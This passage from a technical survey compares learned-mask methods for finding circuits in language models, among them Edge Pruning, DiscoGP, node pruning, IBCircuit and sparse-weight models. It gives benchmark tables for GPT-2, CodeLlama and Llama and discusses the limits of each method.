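On gendered pronouns and on IOI with one sentence template, Edge Pruning was about as good as ACDC and attribution patching for large circuits and slightly better for small ones. Its advantage was much larger on greater-than and on IOI with 30 templates. There, an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges (about 390) matched the full model as well as an ACDC circuit with 3.2% (about 1,040). Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that the simpler tasks are easy enough that methods that test one edge at a time can work well despite ignoring interactions between edges.

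They then varied the number of IOI examples, with every method keeping 3.4% of the edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the running time on one H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
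| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

If the full model is certain of the right name, giving each of the two names a 50% chance results in a divergence of 0.69, and only Edge Pruning has a lower divergence than that.

Edge Pruning's real advantage here is fidelity. Its speed at 100,000 examples is less impressive than it looks. It runs for a fixed number of steps and processes about 96,000 examples however many are available, so its running time hardly changes. Attribution patching gains nothing from the extra examples, so there is no reason to run it on all of them, and on 200 examples it is 130 times faster than Edge Pruning.

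Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether the edges that matter in the circuit also matter in the full model. They removed one circuit edge at a time, first from the circuit and then from the full model, and measured the change in output. Every edge that was important to the model was also important to the circuit. But some edges mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because the full model has backups that the mask removed. Runs with 12 random seeds gave circuits of similar size and fidelity, but two circuits typically shared only 50 to 70% of their combined edges.

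A stricter test needs a model whose true circuit is known. Tracr provides such models by compiling short programs into the weights of small transformers. Bhaskar and colleagues tried one program that reverses a list and another that tracks what fraction of the symbols so far are x's. With zero ablation, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC had done the same, so this test doesn't show which method is better. The list-reversing model took some tuning to avoid pruning too little or too much, and on an ordinary model researchers have no known circuit to check the tuning against.

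### Two ways of prompting CodeLlama

Bhaskar and colleagues next applied Edge Pruning to the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They wanted to know whether the model uses the same mechanism when the prompt gives an instruction as when it gives three solved examples and no instruction.

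They trained one mask for each prompt and tested each circuit on both prompts. The last row is for the circuit made of the edges that both circuits share.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Trained on instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Trained on examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

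Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three points of the full model on its own prompt. The edges shared by the two circuits make up 62.7% of the smaller one, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism explains much of the performance in both settings, and that each setting also uses some additional parts.

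However, the circuits do not transfer equally well. The circuit trained on examples scores about 6 points below the full model on the instruction prompt, while the circuit trained on the instruction scores about 15 points below it on the examples prompt. To read solved examples, the model may need edges that it never uses on the instruction prompt.

It is also unclear how much of the overlap is specific to Boolean logic. Both prompts end in an expression and require the answer "True" or "False", so any circuit must process the same symbols and output one of the same two words. A third circuit, for an unrelated true-or-false task, would show how many of the 653 edges only handle this shared format.

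Finding the edges also doesn't explain what they compute, and the researchers interpreted only one small region. For an expression of the form "a and b", a head in layer 8 attends from the operator to a, and a head in layer 10 attends from b to the operator and reads the first head's output. Together, the two heads could compute the value of the expression. The pattern persists even when a is a nested expression that the model may not have evaluated yet. Bhaskar and colleagues speculate that the model predicts the value of a and checks it later, but they did not test this.

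Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, compared with 45 minutes on one GPU for GPT-2. Edge Pruning is therefore possible at this scale, but it takes too much compute to run routinely on many behaviours.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used Edge Pruning to ask a similar question about a much smaller transformer, with 2.4 million parameters. The model was trained on several interleaved number sequences, each with its own label. When a label reappears, the model has to resume that sequence. It must look up the label to predict the first value, but after that it can recognise the sequence from the values themselves. The circuits for the first and second values were completely distinct, and the model learned to predict the second value earlier in training. This difference in timing is evidence from outside the mask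 that the two predictions use separate mechanisms, which makes that conclusion more convincing than the circuits alone would.

### Learned constants and noise in place of corrupted inputs

Edge Pruning needs a corrupted version of every example. This is easy to make when a sentence contains a name that can be swapped, but for many behaviours it is unclear what the corrupted version should be. Two later methods don't need corrupted examples during training because they replace removed activations with other values.

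Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace a component's output with the constant vector that harms the model's performance least. They argue that an ordinary ablation deletes information the model needed but may also insert misleading information, for example by making the model treat the sentence as a different one. Only the harm from the deletion measures the component's importance.

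Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant a* that minimises the expected difference from the full model's output. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better on average. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they can at best tie. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of different constants, none of which is lower than the loss of a*. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11% of the loss caused by zero ablation and 33% of that caused by mean ablation. Gradient descent finds the constants, one vector per node, while it trains the mask.

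Li and Janson also replaced the hard concrete gate. In their method, uniform gradient sampling, each edge has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the circuit, and w = θ(1 − θ). At each step, the gate is

- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability w;
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2;
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2.

An undecided edge with θ = 0.5 has a fractional mask on 25% of draws, compared with only 9% for an edge with θ = 0.9. Only fractional draws supply a gradient from the output, so training mostly adjusts the undecided edges, while most other edges are fully on or off.

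On IOI and greater-than, this method beat ACDC, attribution patching and hard concrete edge gates at every circuit size and with every type of ablation Li and Janson used. On IOI with counterfactual ablation, it found a 385-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest comparable ACDC circuit had more than twice as many edges. Switching to optimal ablation lowered the divergence by 32% for circuits of 1,000 edges.

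Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between trained circuits and those found by hand. With other ablations, trained circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had 70 to 85% lower loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of equal size were only 29% better on IOI and 42% better on greater-than. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the manual circuits were nearly right and that earlier ablations had penalised them unfairly.

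The low losses may also be partly due to the constants rather than the circuit. The constants carry no information about the current sentence, but they are trained on the task and can carry information about it, such as a general bias towards answering with a name.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use noise instead. Each component's activation h becomes

λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of that component's activations in the current batch. For an edge mask, the same mixture applies to each connection. Training learns only the mixing weights λ, and the noise follows from the batch. The loss adds the KL divergence from the full model to a second term that penalises information flowing through the components. This trade-off is known as an information bottleneck. A component that the task doesn't need can be drowned in noise at no cost to the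 output, so its λ falls. At the end, Bian and colleagues keep the components with the highest λ.

The main advantage is that nobody has to design corrupted inputs to find the circuit. The noise is also a broader test than a counterfactual, because it disturbs whatever varies across the batch.

With edge masks on GPT-2 small, IBCircuit found more faithful circuits than ACDC and attribution patching on both IOI and greater-than. In GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, it beat attribution patching on IOI for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges out of 2.2 million. Its masks over attention heads matched the hand-found IOI circuit better than the alternatives did, but they did worse than ACDC on small greater-than circuits. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder for their method because it has many right answers.

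*IBCircuit* still uses corrupted inputs to test the finished circuits, so it removes the need for them only from the search. It does not include a comparison with Edge Pruning. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S³martCirc*, later ran both methods as baselines, with Edge Pruning adapted to nodes, and judged each circuit by how much accuracy the model loses without it. When GPT-2 had to complete three-letter acronyms, removing the circuit found by their own mask cut accuracy by 97.5%. Plain activation patching came second at 54.7%, ahead of both IBCircuit and node-level Edge Pruning. The test puts these two at a disadvantage because they train the circuit to work alone but do not train the rest of the model to fail without it.

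### Learned masks on a shared benchmark

In the comparisons so far, researchers tested their own methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) so that everyone would use the same models, prompts and corrupted inputs. Its circuit track uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

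For each method, the benchmark measures the normalised fidelity f, where 1 means full recovery, at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Two scores summarise the curve:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

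CPR and CMD can rate the same circuits very differently. If f were 1 at every size, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If f were 2 at every size, CPR would rise to 2, but CMD would be as bad as for a circuit that does nothing. A circuit can push f above 1 by leaving out components that favour the wrong answer. CPR therefore measures how well a method finds the parts that help with the task, while CMD measures how closely the circuits match the model.

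EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching that averages gradients, was the best method on average in 2025. Uniform gradient sampling, the only learned mask among the original circuit baselines, was close behind on CMD but needed too much memory for the two larger models. Optimal ablation did poorly, but only in a simplified test in which Mueller and colleagues learned the constants separately and used them with attribution patching. They also scored all circuits with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found using the same ablation.

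Later in 2025, the organisers ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), combined the two approaches. Mondorf and colleagues used EAP-IG scores as the starting values of the gates, then trained the gates with Edge Pruning. Their hybrid averages the result with those of three kinds of attribution patching. The table shows the three cases that all these methods could handle.

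| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CMD / CPR | IOI, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5: CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 / – | 0.03 / – | 0.20 / – |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |

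The extra training mostly raised CPR. CMD had little room to improve, at least on IOI. So Edge Pruning's large lead over plain attribution patching on GPT-2 is weak evidence of how it compares with EAP-IG, which takes far less compute. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

A learned-mask method has since taken first place on the leaderboard, which ranks methods by CPR. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) drops the size penalty and the random gates. Each training step draws a random circuit size k and sets every gate to sigmoid(score + c), with c chosen so that the gates add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the gates are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. One training run ranks all the components and yields a circuit of any size, whereas Edge Pruning needs a new run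 for each target size. The edge version scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A circuit that matches the model perfectly has a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 must come mostly from overshoot. Arora and colleagues trained their masks to maximise the logit difference, which encourages overshoot. They acknowledge that CPR has flaws and also report good results on a measure based only on whether the circuit favours the right answer.

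In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared the node version of Matryoshka attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner also trains a score for each component by gradient descent, but it looks for sets of components whose removal does the most damage. The sum of 1 − CMD over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution, where a perfect method would get 12. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, though.

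In a separate comparison on attention heads, with fifteen combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed each circuit from the model and measured the harm to its own task and to others. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage to their own task in twelve cases, and JuntaLearner did better in thirteen when the damage to other tasks was subtracted. When only the circuit remained, Matryoshka attribution preserved performance better in eight cases. Each method did best on the kind of test that resembles its training objective, so a ranking of circuit-finding methods depends heavily on whether the user wants a circuit that performs the task, one that matches the model, or one that the model needs.

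## DiscoGP and multi-granular pruning: masks over weights, neurons and heads

An edge mask treats a whole attention head or MLP block as one unit. If the mask keeps one path through an MLP block of GPT-2 small, the circuit includes all 3,072 of the block's neurons and its 4.7 million weights, even if the behaviour depends on only a few of them. DiscoGP and multi-granular node pruning also mask parts within these components. DiscoGP puts a gate on every weight as well as every edge, while multi-granular node pruning puts gates on blocks, heads and neurons in the same run.

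### Why the size of the masked unit matters

Treating each neuron as a node and training an edge mask would give a finer circuit, but the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and each can send its output to every neuron in every later layer. That makes about 620 million edges, compared with 32,000 in the usual graph. Edge Pruning would also have to store each neuron's output separately.

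A mask over weights needs fewer gates, about 85 million if it leaves out the embeddings. Sparse weights need not yield few nodes, however, because a neuron keeps responding to its input until the mask has removed all of its incoming weights. Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 of these. Suppose a mask keeps 1.87% of the weights, scattered at random. The average neuron then keeps 14 incoming weights, and the probability that it loses all of them is

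(1 − 0.0187)⁷⁶⁸ ≈ 0.0000005,

or one in two million. Almost certainly, all 36,864 neurons stay active. Trained masks are not random, but the size penalty counts weights and not neurons. Removing the last 14 weights of one neuron earns the same reward as removing one weight from each of 14 neurons, so nothing in the loss favours clearing out whole neurons.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with larger units in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They trained a weight mask for indirect object identification (IOI) that kept only 1.87% of the weights of GPT-2 small, but 93.6% of the nodes (MLP blocks and the query, key, value and output parts of each head) still had at least one weight left. The mask therefore revealed very little about which components do the task.

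### How DiscoGP works

Yu and colleagues developed DiscoGP to prune weights and edges together. It uses Gumbel-sigmoid gates, rounded to 0 or 1 in the forward pass, and zero ablation. The loss has three terms:

loss = L_fidelity + λ_c × L_complete + λ_s × L_sparse.

The fidelity term is −log p(ŷ), where ŷ is the full model's answer and p(ŷ) is the probability that the circuit gives it. Edge Pruning compares the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's, but DiscoGP only rewards the circuit for choosing the same answer.

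The completeness term uses the complementary mask, which closes every open gate and opens every closed one. It therefore runs the model without the circuit. If the task has K possible answers, and q₁ to q_K are the probabilities the remaining model gives them, the term is

L_complete = −(1/K) × (log q₁ + … + log q_K).

This is lowest when all the answers are equally likely. With two names, it is 0.69 if the remaining model gives each a 50% chance, and 1.20 if it gives either one 90%. A remaining model that is reliably wrong therefore scores as badly as one that is reliably right.

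In the earlier example of two redundant heads, the mask kept only one. The discarded head would still give the right answer in the complementary model, so the completeness term pushes the mask to include both.

The sparsity term is the average probability that a weight's gate is open plus the average probability that an edge's gate is open. DiscoGP averages the two groups separately, so the 85 million weights do not dominate the 32,000 edges.

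None of these terms requires the surviving parts to be connected, so an edge may stay open even if it leads to a node whose output is not passed on. After training, DiscoGP therefore deletes every node that has lost all its weights, and searches backwards from the output to delete anything that cannot affect it.

### DiscoGP's results on language models

The table shows how much of GPT-2 small each mask kept on IOI and how often the resulting circuit chose the correct name of the two.

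| Method | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mask only | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Edge mask only | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| DiscoGP, both masks | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |
| ACDC | 100% | 28.8% | 2.45% | 51.6% |

The joint mask is slightly smaller than either mask alone by every measure, but nearly all of the reduction in nodes comes from the edge mask. Removing the circuit it finds lowers the model's accuracy to 49.2%, about chance. On questions about facts, such as the capital of Canada, even the joint mask kept 80.8% of the nodes.

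ACDC scored 51.6% partly because of how Yu and colleagues tested it. ACDC searches for circuits that work when corrupted activations replace the missing parts, but Yu and colleagues replaced those parts with zeros. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that ACDC circuits with 1.1% of the edges got 91% of IOI sentences right with corrupted activations. With zeros, ACDC needed 6.8% of the edges to reach 87.5%.

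Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because, in their view, the usual replacements leave too much information in place. They measured the cosine similarity between the original vector on each edge and its replacement (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). On IOI, the average was 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for counterfactual ablation, but only 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. So when a circuit is tested with counterfactual ablation, the parts it supposedly excludes still contribute a lot to its performance.

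That is a fair objection to calling such a circuit self-sufficient, but a counterfactual is meant to remove only the information about which name is correct, and a similarity of 0.996 is compatible with that. Counterfactual ablation finds the parts that distinguish the two names. Zero ablation has to find a larger set, which can do the whole task alone, and this set is more likely to be a new solution because zeros push the model into unusual states.

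A later version of the work, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), calls circuits that work with zero ablation "sheaves". It includes six tests of grammatical agreement, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Katherine can't help". DiscoGP's circuits were 95 to 100% accurate on these tests with 0.2 to 1.6% of the weights and 1.7 to 6.2% of the edges.

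To study factual recall, Yu and colleagues trained a separate mask for each of 12 relations, such as "capital of" or "native language", using only questions that GPT-2 answered correctly. The circuits averaged 93.1% accuracy on the training questions but 77.6% on new ones. On capitals, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 69.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to the model storing different facts in different weights, so that a mask trained on some capitals removes the weights that hold the others. The mask may also have overfitted. Either way, the result is better described as a circuit for the training facts than for recalling capitals in general.

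In these circuits, MLP blocks kept far more weights than attention layers, especially in the lower layers. Most surviving edges in the upper layers ran from MLP blocks to attention heads. This fits an earlier hypothesis that MLP blocks look up a fact and attention heads then carry it to the position where the model uses it.

The completeness term does not make a circuit unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran DiscoGP's edge mask on IOI with an added penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits that both scored 100% but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges. Removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though the remaining model still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges. Low accuracy after removing a circuit therefore shows that the removal does damage, but the remaining model may still contain most of another working circuit.

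### Gates on blocks, heads and neurons

Haider and colleagues put gates on nodes only, but at several levels. Each layer of GPT-2 small gets

- one gate for the attention layer and one for the MLP block;
- 12 gates for the attention heads;
- 768 gates for the individual values that the attention heads produce;
- 3,072 gates for the MLP block's neurons and 768 for the values it outputs.

This makes about 55,000 gates in total, or fewer than two for every edge in the usual graph, although the mask reaches single neurons.

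During training, the model processes the clean and corrupted inputs side by side, and a gate at each node blends the two activations. Every later block receives the same blended output, so the method can use the ordinary running sum of the residual stream, without the separate storage that Edge Pruning needs.

The loss is

(1 − λ) × (KL divergence + margin loss) + λ × size penalty.

The margin loss is max(0, M − d), where d is the circuit's logit difference between the right answer and a distractor, and M is the desired margin. For example, if M is 2 and d is 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and when d is 2 or more, the loss is zero. Haider and colleagues normalise the size penalty within each level because the many neuron gates would otherwise outweigh the few block gates.

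After training, they round the gates and remove any component whose parent has been removed. If the gate of an MLP block is closed, all the neurons inside it count as removed, even if their own gates are open. The mask can therefore remove a whole block with one gate where possible, and remove individual neurons elsewhere.

Their comparison on GPT-2 small uses IOI, gendered pronouns and greater-than.

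| Task | Method | Heads kept | MLP neurons kept | Edges kept | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Attribution patching | 80.6% | 100% | 3.3% | 2.447 | 0% |
| | Edge Pruning | 57.0% | 100% | 5.2% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| | DiscoGP | 41.0% | 100% | 1.5% | 6.687 | 93.1% |
| | Node pruning | 23.6% | 26.4% | 6.3% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | Attribution patching | 73.6% | 100% | 6.3% | 0.148 | 90.3% |
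| | Edge Pruning | 27.8% | 100% | 1.1% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| | DiscoGP | 86.1% | 100% | 4.2% | 5.090 | 95.2% |
| | Node pruning | 22.2% | 8.9% | 5.3% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Greater-than | Attribution patching | 78.5% | 100% | 4.1% | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| | Edge Pruning | 25.0% | 100% | 1.3% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| | DiscoGP | 29.2% | 83.3% | 1.4% | 2.812 | 61.5% |
| | Node pruning | 6.2% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

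Node pruning keeps the fewest heads and by far the fewest neurons. Its greater-than circuit has nine heads and 3,366 neurons spread over six MLP blocks, so more than 80% of the neurons in those blocks were unnecessary. For IOI, just under half were unnecessary.

The neuron comparison overstates the method's advantage, though, because attribution patching and Edge Pruning have no gates on neurons and so could not remove any from a block they kept. DiscoGP could remove neurons, but all 36,864 stayed active in its IOI circuit, as expected from the calculation for random masks.

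Edge Pruning circuits match the model's outputs more closely than the node circuits on all three tasks. The gap in KL divergence is large on IOI (0.169 against 0.466) and on pronouns, but tiny on greater-than. One possible reason is the margin loss, which rewards a clear preference for the right answer even if the model's own preference is weaker. On IOI, the average logit difference was 5.0 for the node circuit and 3.6 for the Edge Pruning circuit. The node circuit also had only about a quarter of the neurons, so the KL figures alone do not show which method searches better.

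Haider and colleagues measured a KL of 6.687 for DiscoGP, far above the 0.020 that Yu and colleagues found on the same task. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team compared. Yu and colleagues used only the probabilities of the possible answers, while Haider and colleagues used the whole vocabulary. A DiscoGP circuit can choose correctly between "Mary" and "John" and still assign all other words very different probabilities from the full model's.

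The type of ablation also affects which parts of the model pruning keeps. DiscoGP kept all 12 MLP blocks for IOI, whereas node pruning kept six. The other six may do the same thing for every sentence, and the counterfactual ablation used in node pruning cannot detect such blocks.

The edge counts for node pruning are upper limits because they assume that every surviving node is connected to every later one. Node masks do not identify which surviving nodes exchange information, so Haider and colleagues trained an edge mask on top of an IOI node circuit. This reduced the share of edges from 6.6% to 2.9% and accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%. It took only 1.3 GB of extra memory because most of the nodes had already been pruned.

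### Memory, speed and Llama

The savings in memory are the clearest advantage of node pruning.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 49 minutes | 17.6 GB |
| Node pruning | 6 minutes | 6.3 GB |

The memory figure for attribution patching is misleading because the implementation loaded the whole dataset as one batch, and smaller batches would need much less memory. The comparison with Edge Pruning and DiscoGP is more informative because both train a mask over many steps.

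Haider and colleagues could therefore run their method on Llama 3.1-8B on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory. The IOI circuit kept 9.0% of the heads and 71.9% of the MLP blocks, while the pronoun circuit kept 5.5% of the heads and 59.4% of the MLP blocks. They did not run the other methods on this model because of the computation required. Edge Pruning needed 32 larger GPUs on CodeLlama-13B, although that was for a different task and a larger model.

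They studied the IOI circuit of a smaller model, Llama 3.2-1B, more closely. The circuit kept 58 of 512 heads, nearly all of them in the second half of the network. Some of the last heads attend to the correct name and raise its score, and others attend to the repeated name and lower its score, much like heads in the circuit found by hand in GPT-2. Five runs from different starting values gave very similar circuits, which suggests that the training procedure is reliable, but all five may have missed alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues found their least similar circuits by penalising overlap, not by changing the seed.

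### Combining circuits

If a circuit is a reusable part of a model, combining two circuits might produce a network with both abilities, or even a new ability. Yu and colleagues tested this on their agreement tasks by taking the union of two masks, which keeps everything that either mask keeps. The combined circuits got between 80% and 100% right on each task, so they largely kept both abilities. The extra parts sometimes interfered, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 100% to 80.3%.

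In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) ran a more systematic study of tasks that are related by design. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "reverse A B C" gives "C B A", "repeat A B C" gives "A B C A B C", and "echo A B C" gives "A B C C". For each operation, they then trained a mask over the outputs of the model's individual neurons.

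Each of their gates is a deterministic function, sigmoid(β × s), where s is trainable and β rises during training, usually to 200. A gate with s = 0.05 starts at 0.51 and ends above 0.9999, while one with s = −0.05 starts at 0.49 and ends near 0. Gates therefore start soft enough to train and finish almost exactly on or off. Five runs on one operation with different random seeds gave identical masks. The method also recovered the correct neurons in small transformers compiled from known programs.

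The circuits ranged from about 13% of the neurons for copying a string to 39% for "prepend", which puts the second of two strings first. Most pairs shared 20 to 30% of their combined neurons. "Reverse", "swap" (exchange the first and last symbols) and "shift" (move the first symbol to the end) shared 36 to 42% with each other. The repeat circuit could also copy strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat them.

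The unions gave mixed results:

| Union | Operation tested | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat + reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap + repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap + reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| Reverse + echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The first row is the most striking, since neither circuit alone echoes more than 6% of the strings correctly. Mondorf and colleagues see this result as a sign of some modularity in the network. But the full model can already echo, and the union contains more of the full model than either circuit does. Adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons to one circuit, in place of the second circuit's, would show whether it matters which neurons are added.

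A circuit's behavior depends on the values that replace the removed neurons as well as on the parts it keeps, and this may explain some of the failures. Mondorf and colleagues used mean ablation and averaged each neuron over examples of a single operation. The neurons removed from a copy circuit therefore still carry a constant signal typical of copying, which may be why the circuit keeps copying when the input specifies a swap. A union takes its replacement values from the first circuit's operation, so in the last row of the table the removed neurons hold values typical of reversing. That union still reverses strings 80% of the time, although it contains every neuron of the echo circuit.

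### Gates that also assign a role

A mask shows which nodes matter but not what they do, and researchers normally work out the roles by hand afterwards. Zheng and colleagues designed S³martCirc to learn both at once. Each attention head or MLP neuron has three trainable coefficients, which should add up to 1. They represent the probabilities that the node is unimportant, mainly passes information along (a passthrough node), or transforms the information (a functional node). A node belongs to the circuit if the last two add up to more than the first.

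To tell the two roles apart, the method calculates how similar the vectors at different token positions are to one another, before and after the node. The score is

F = size of the change in these similarities / size of the original similarities.

Suppose the vectors of two tokens have a similarity of 0.8 going into a node and 0.7 coming out. F is then 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The loss rewards the functional label by F and the passthrough label by 1/F, which here are 0.125 and 8, so the node becomes a passthrough node. It would become a functional node if F were above 1.

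Training starts with a warm-up that only searches for important nodes, using the KL divergence from the full model and the accuracy of the answers. It then alternates between searching for important nodes and assigning roles. The alternation seems to matter a lot. On three-letter acronyms in GPT-2, removing the circuit lowered accuracy by 97.5% with alternation, but by only 4.3% when Zheng and colleagues finished the search before assigning any roles.

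On IOI in GPT-2, removing the method's circuit cut accuracy by 96.0%, compared with 70.7% for activation patching. The method's circuits were about twice as large (76 nodes against 39), but removing 77 random nodes had no effect, so size alone does not explain the result. In Qwen 3 1.7B, removing 12 to 16 nodes eliminated all correct answers on both tasks. Results for Llama 3.2 1B were weaker, and on IOI they varied widely between runs.

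These tests show that the nodes are necessary for the task, but not that they are sufficient. Removing a handful of nodes might also damage the model in general, and testing it on unrelated tasks would show whether it did.

There is less evidence for the roles that S³martCirc assigns to heads. It recovered four of the eight heads in an acronym circuit that had been found by hand. As expected, it labelled one head, which copies information from the previous token, as passthrough and another, which promotes the correct letter, as functional. The other two can play either role, so they can't be used to check the labels.

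The score is also crude for single neurons. A neuron outputs one number per token, and the cosine similarity of two numbers can only be 1 or −1, depending on whether their signs match. F therefore doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds to each token, which is usually what researchers want to know.

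## Node masks in weight-sparse language models

All the masks so far were used on models that nobody designed to have small circuits. In an ordinary (dense) model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed changing the model as well as the search. They train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, then use a mask over nodes to find the circuit for each behaviour. With so few connections, the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, and its circuits should be small enough to read.

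### Training with few weights

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then sets all but the largest in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each node location.

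A typical model has 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Doubling a model's width quadruples the number of entries in each matrix, but the researchers can keep the number of nonzero weights the same, so that each neuron has half as many connections on average. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the goal as neurons with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

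### The tasks and the mask

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code.

| Task | What differs in the context | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | The opening quote is single or double | Matching quote |
| Closing a list | The list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
| Type of a variable | The variable starts as a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
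| End of a line | The line is `while True` or `return True` | Colon or new line |

For each task they train a mask as follows:

1. Put a gate on every node, down to single neurons and channels. Its trainable number τ stays between −1 and 1 and by default starts near 0.1, so the whole model is on at first.
2. Open every gate whose τ is positive and close the rest. A closed node outputs its mean activation over the pretraining data. The same gates apply to every prompt and every token position.
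3. Compute the loss, which is the cross-entropy on the task plus c × k, where k is the number of open gates. With c = 0.0001, the value from which tuning starts, closing 100 gates is worth a rise of 0.01 in cross-entropy.
4. Update τ with the straight-through estimator.
5. After training, search by bisection for the value of k at which the circuit just reaches a cross-entropy of 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

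The last step also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, because the rounded circuits are often over- or underconfident. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is principled. The method also needs heavy tuning, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Early runs usually gave poor circuits and later runs gave much better ones, so a large circuit from a single run is weak evidence about the model.

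They also tried hard concrete gates, both for pruning and for making the weights sparse during pretraining. For pruning, the gates did no better than the hard switches. In pretraining on a toy language task, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights, at every level of sparsity.

Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation because a search that uses counterfactuals leaves out the parts of a circuit that handle whatever the two prompts share. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the search would leave out the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, counterfactuals made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

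### How much smaller the circuits are

The main comparison uses a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits have roughly 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's, averaged over the tasks.

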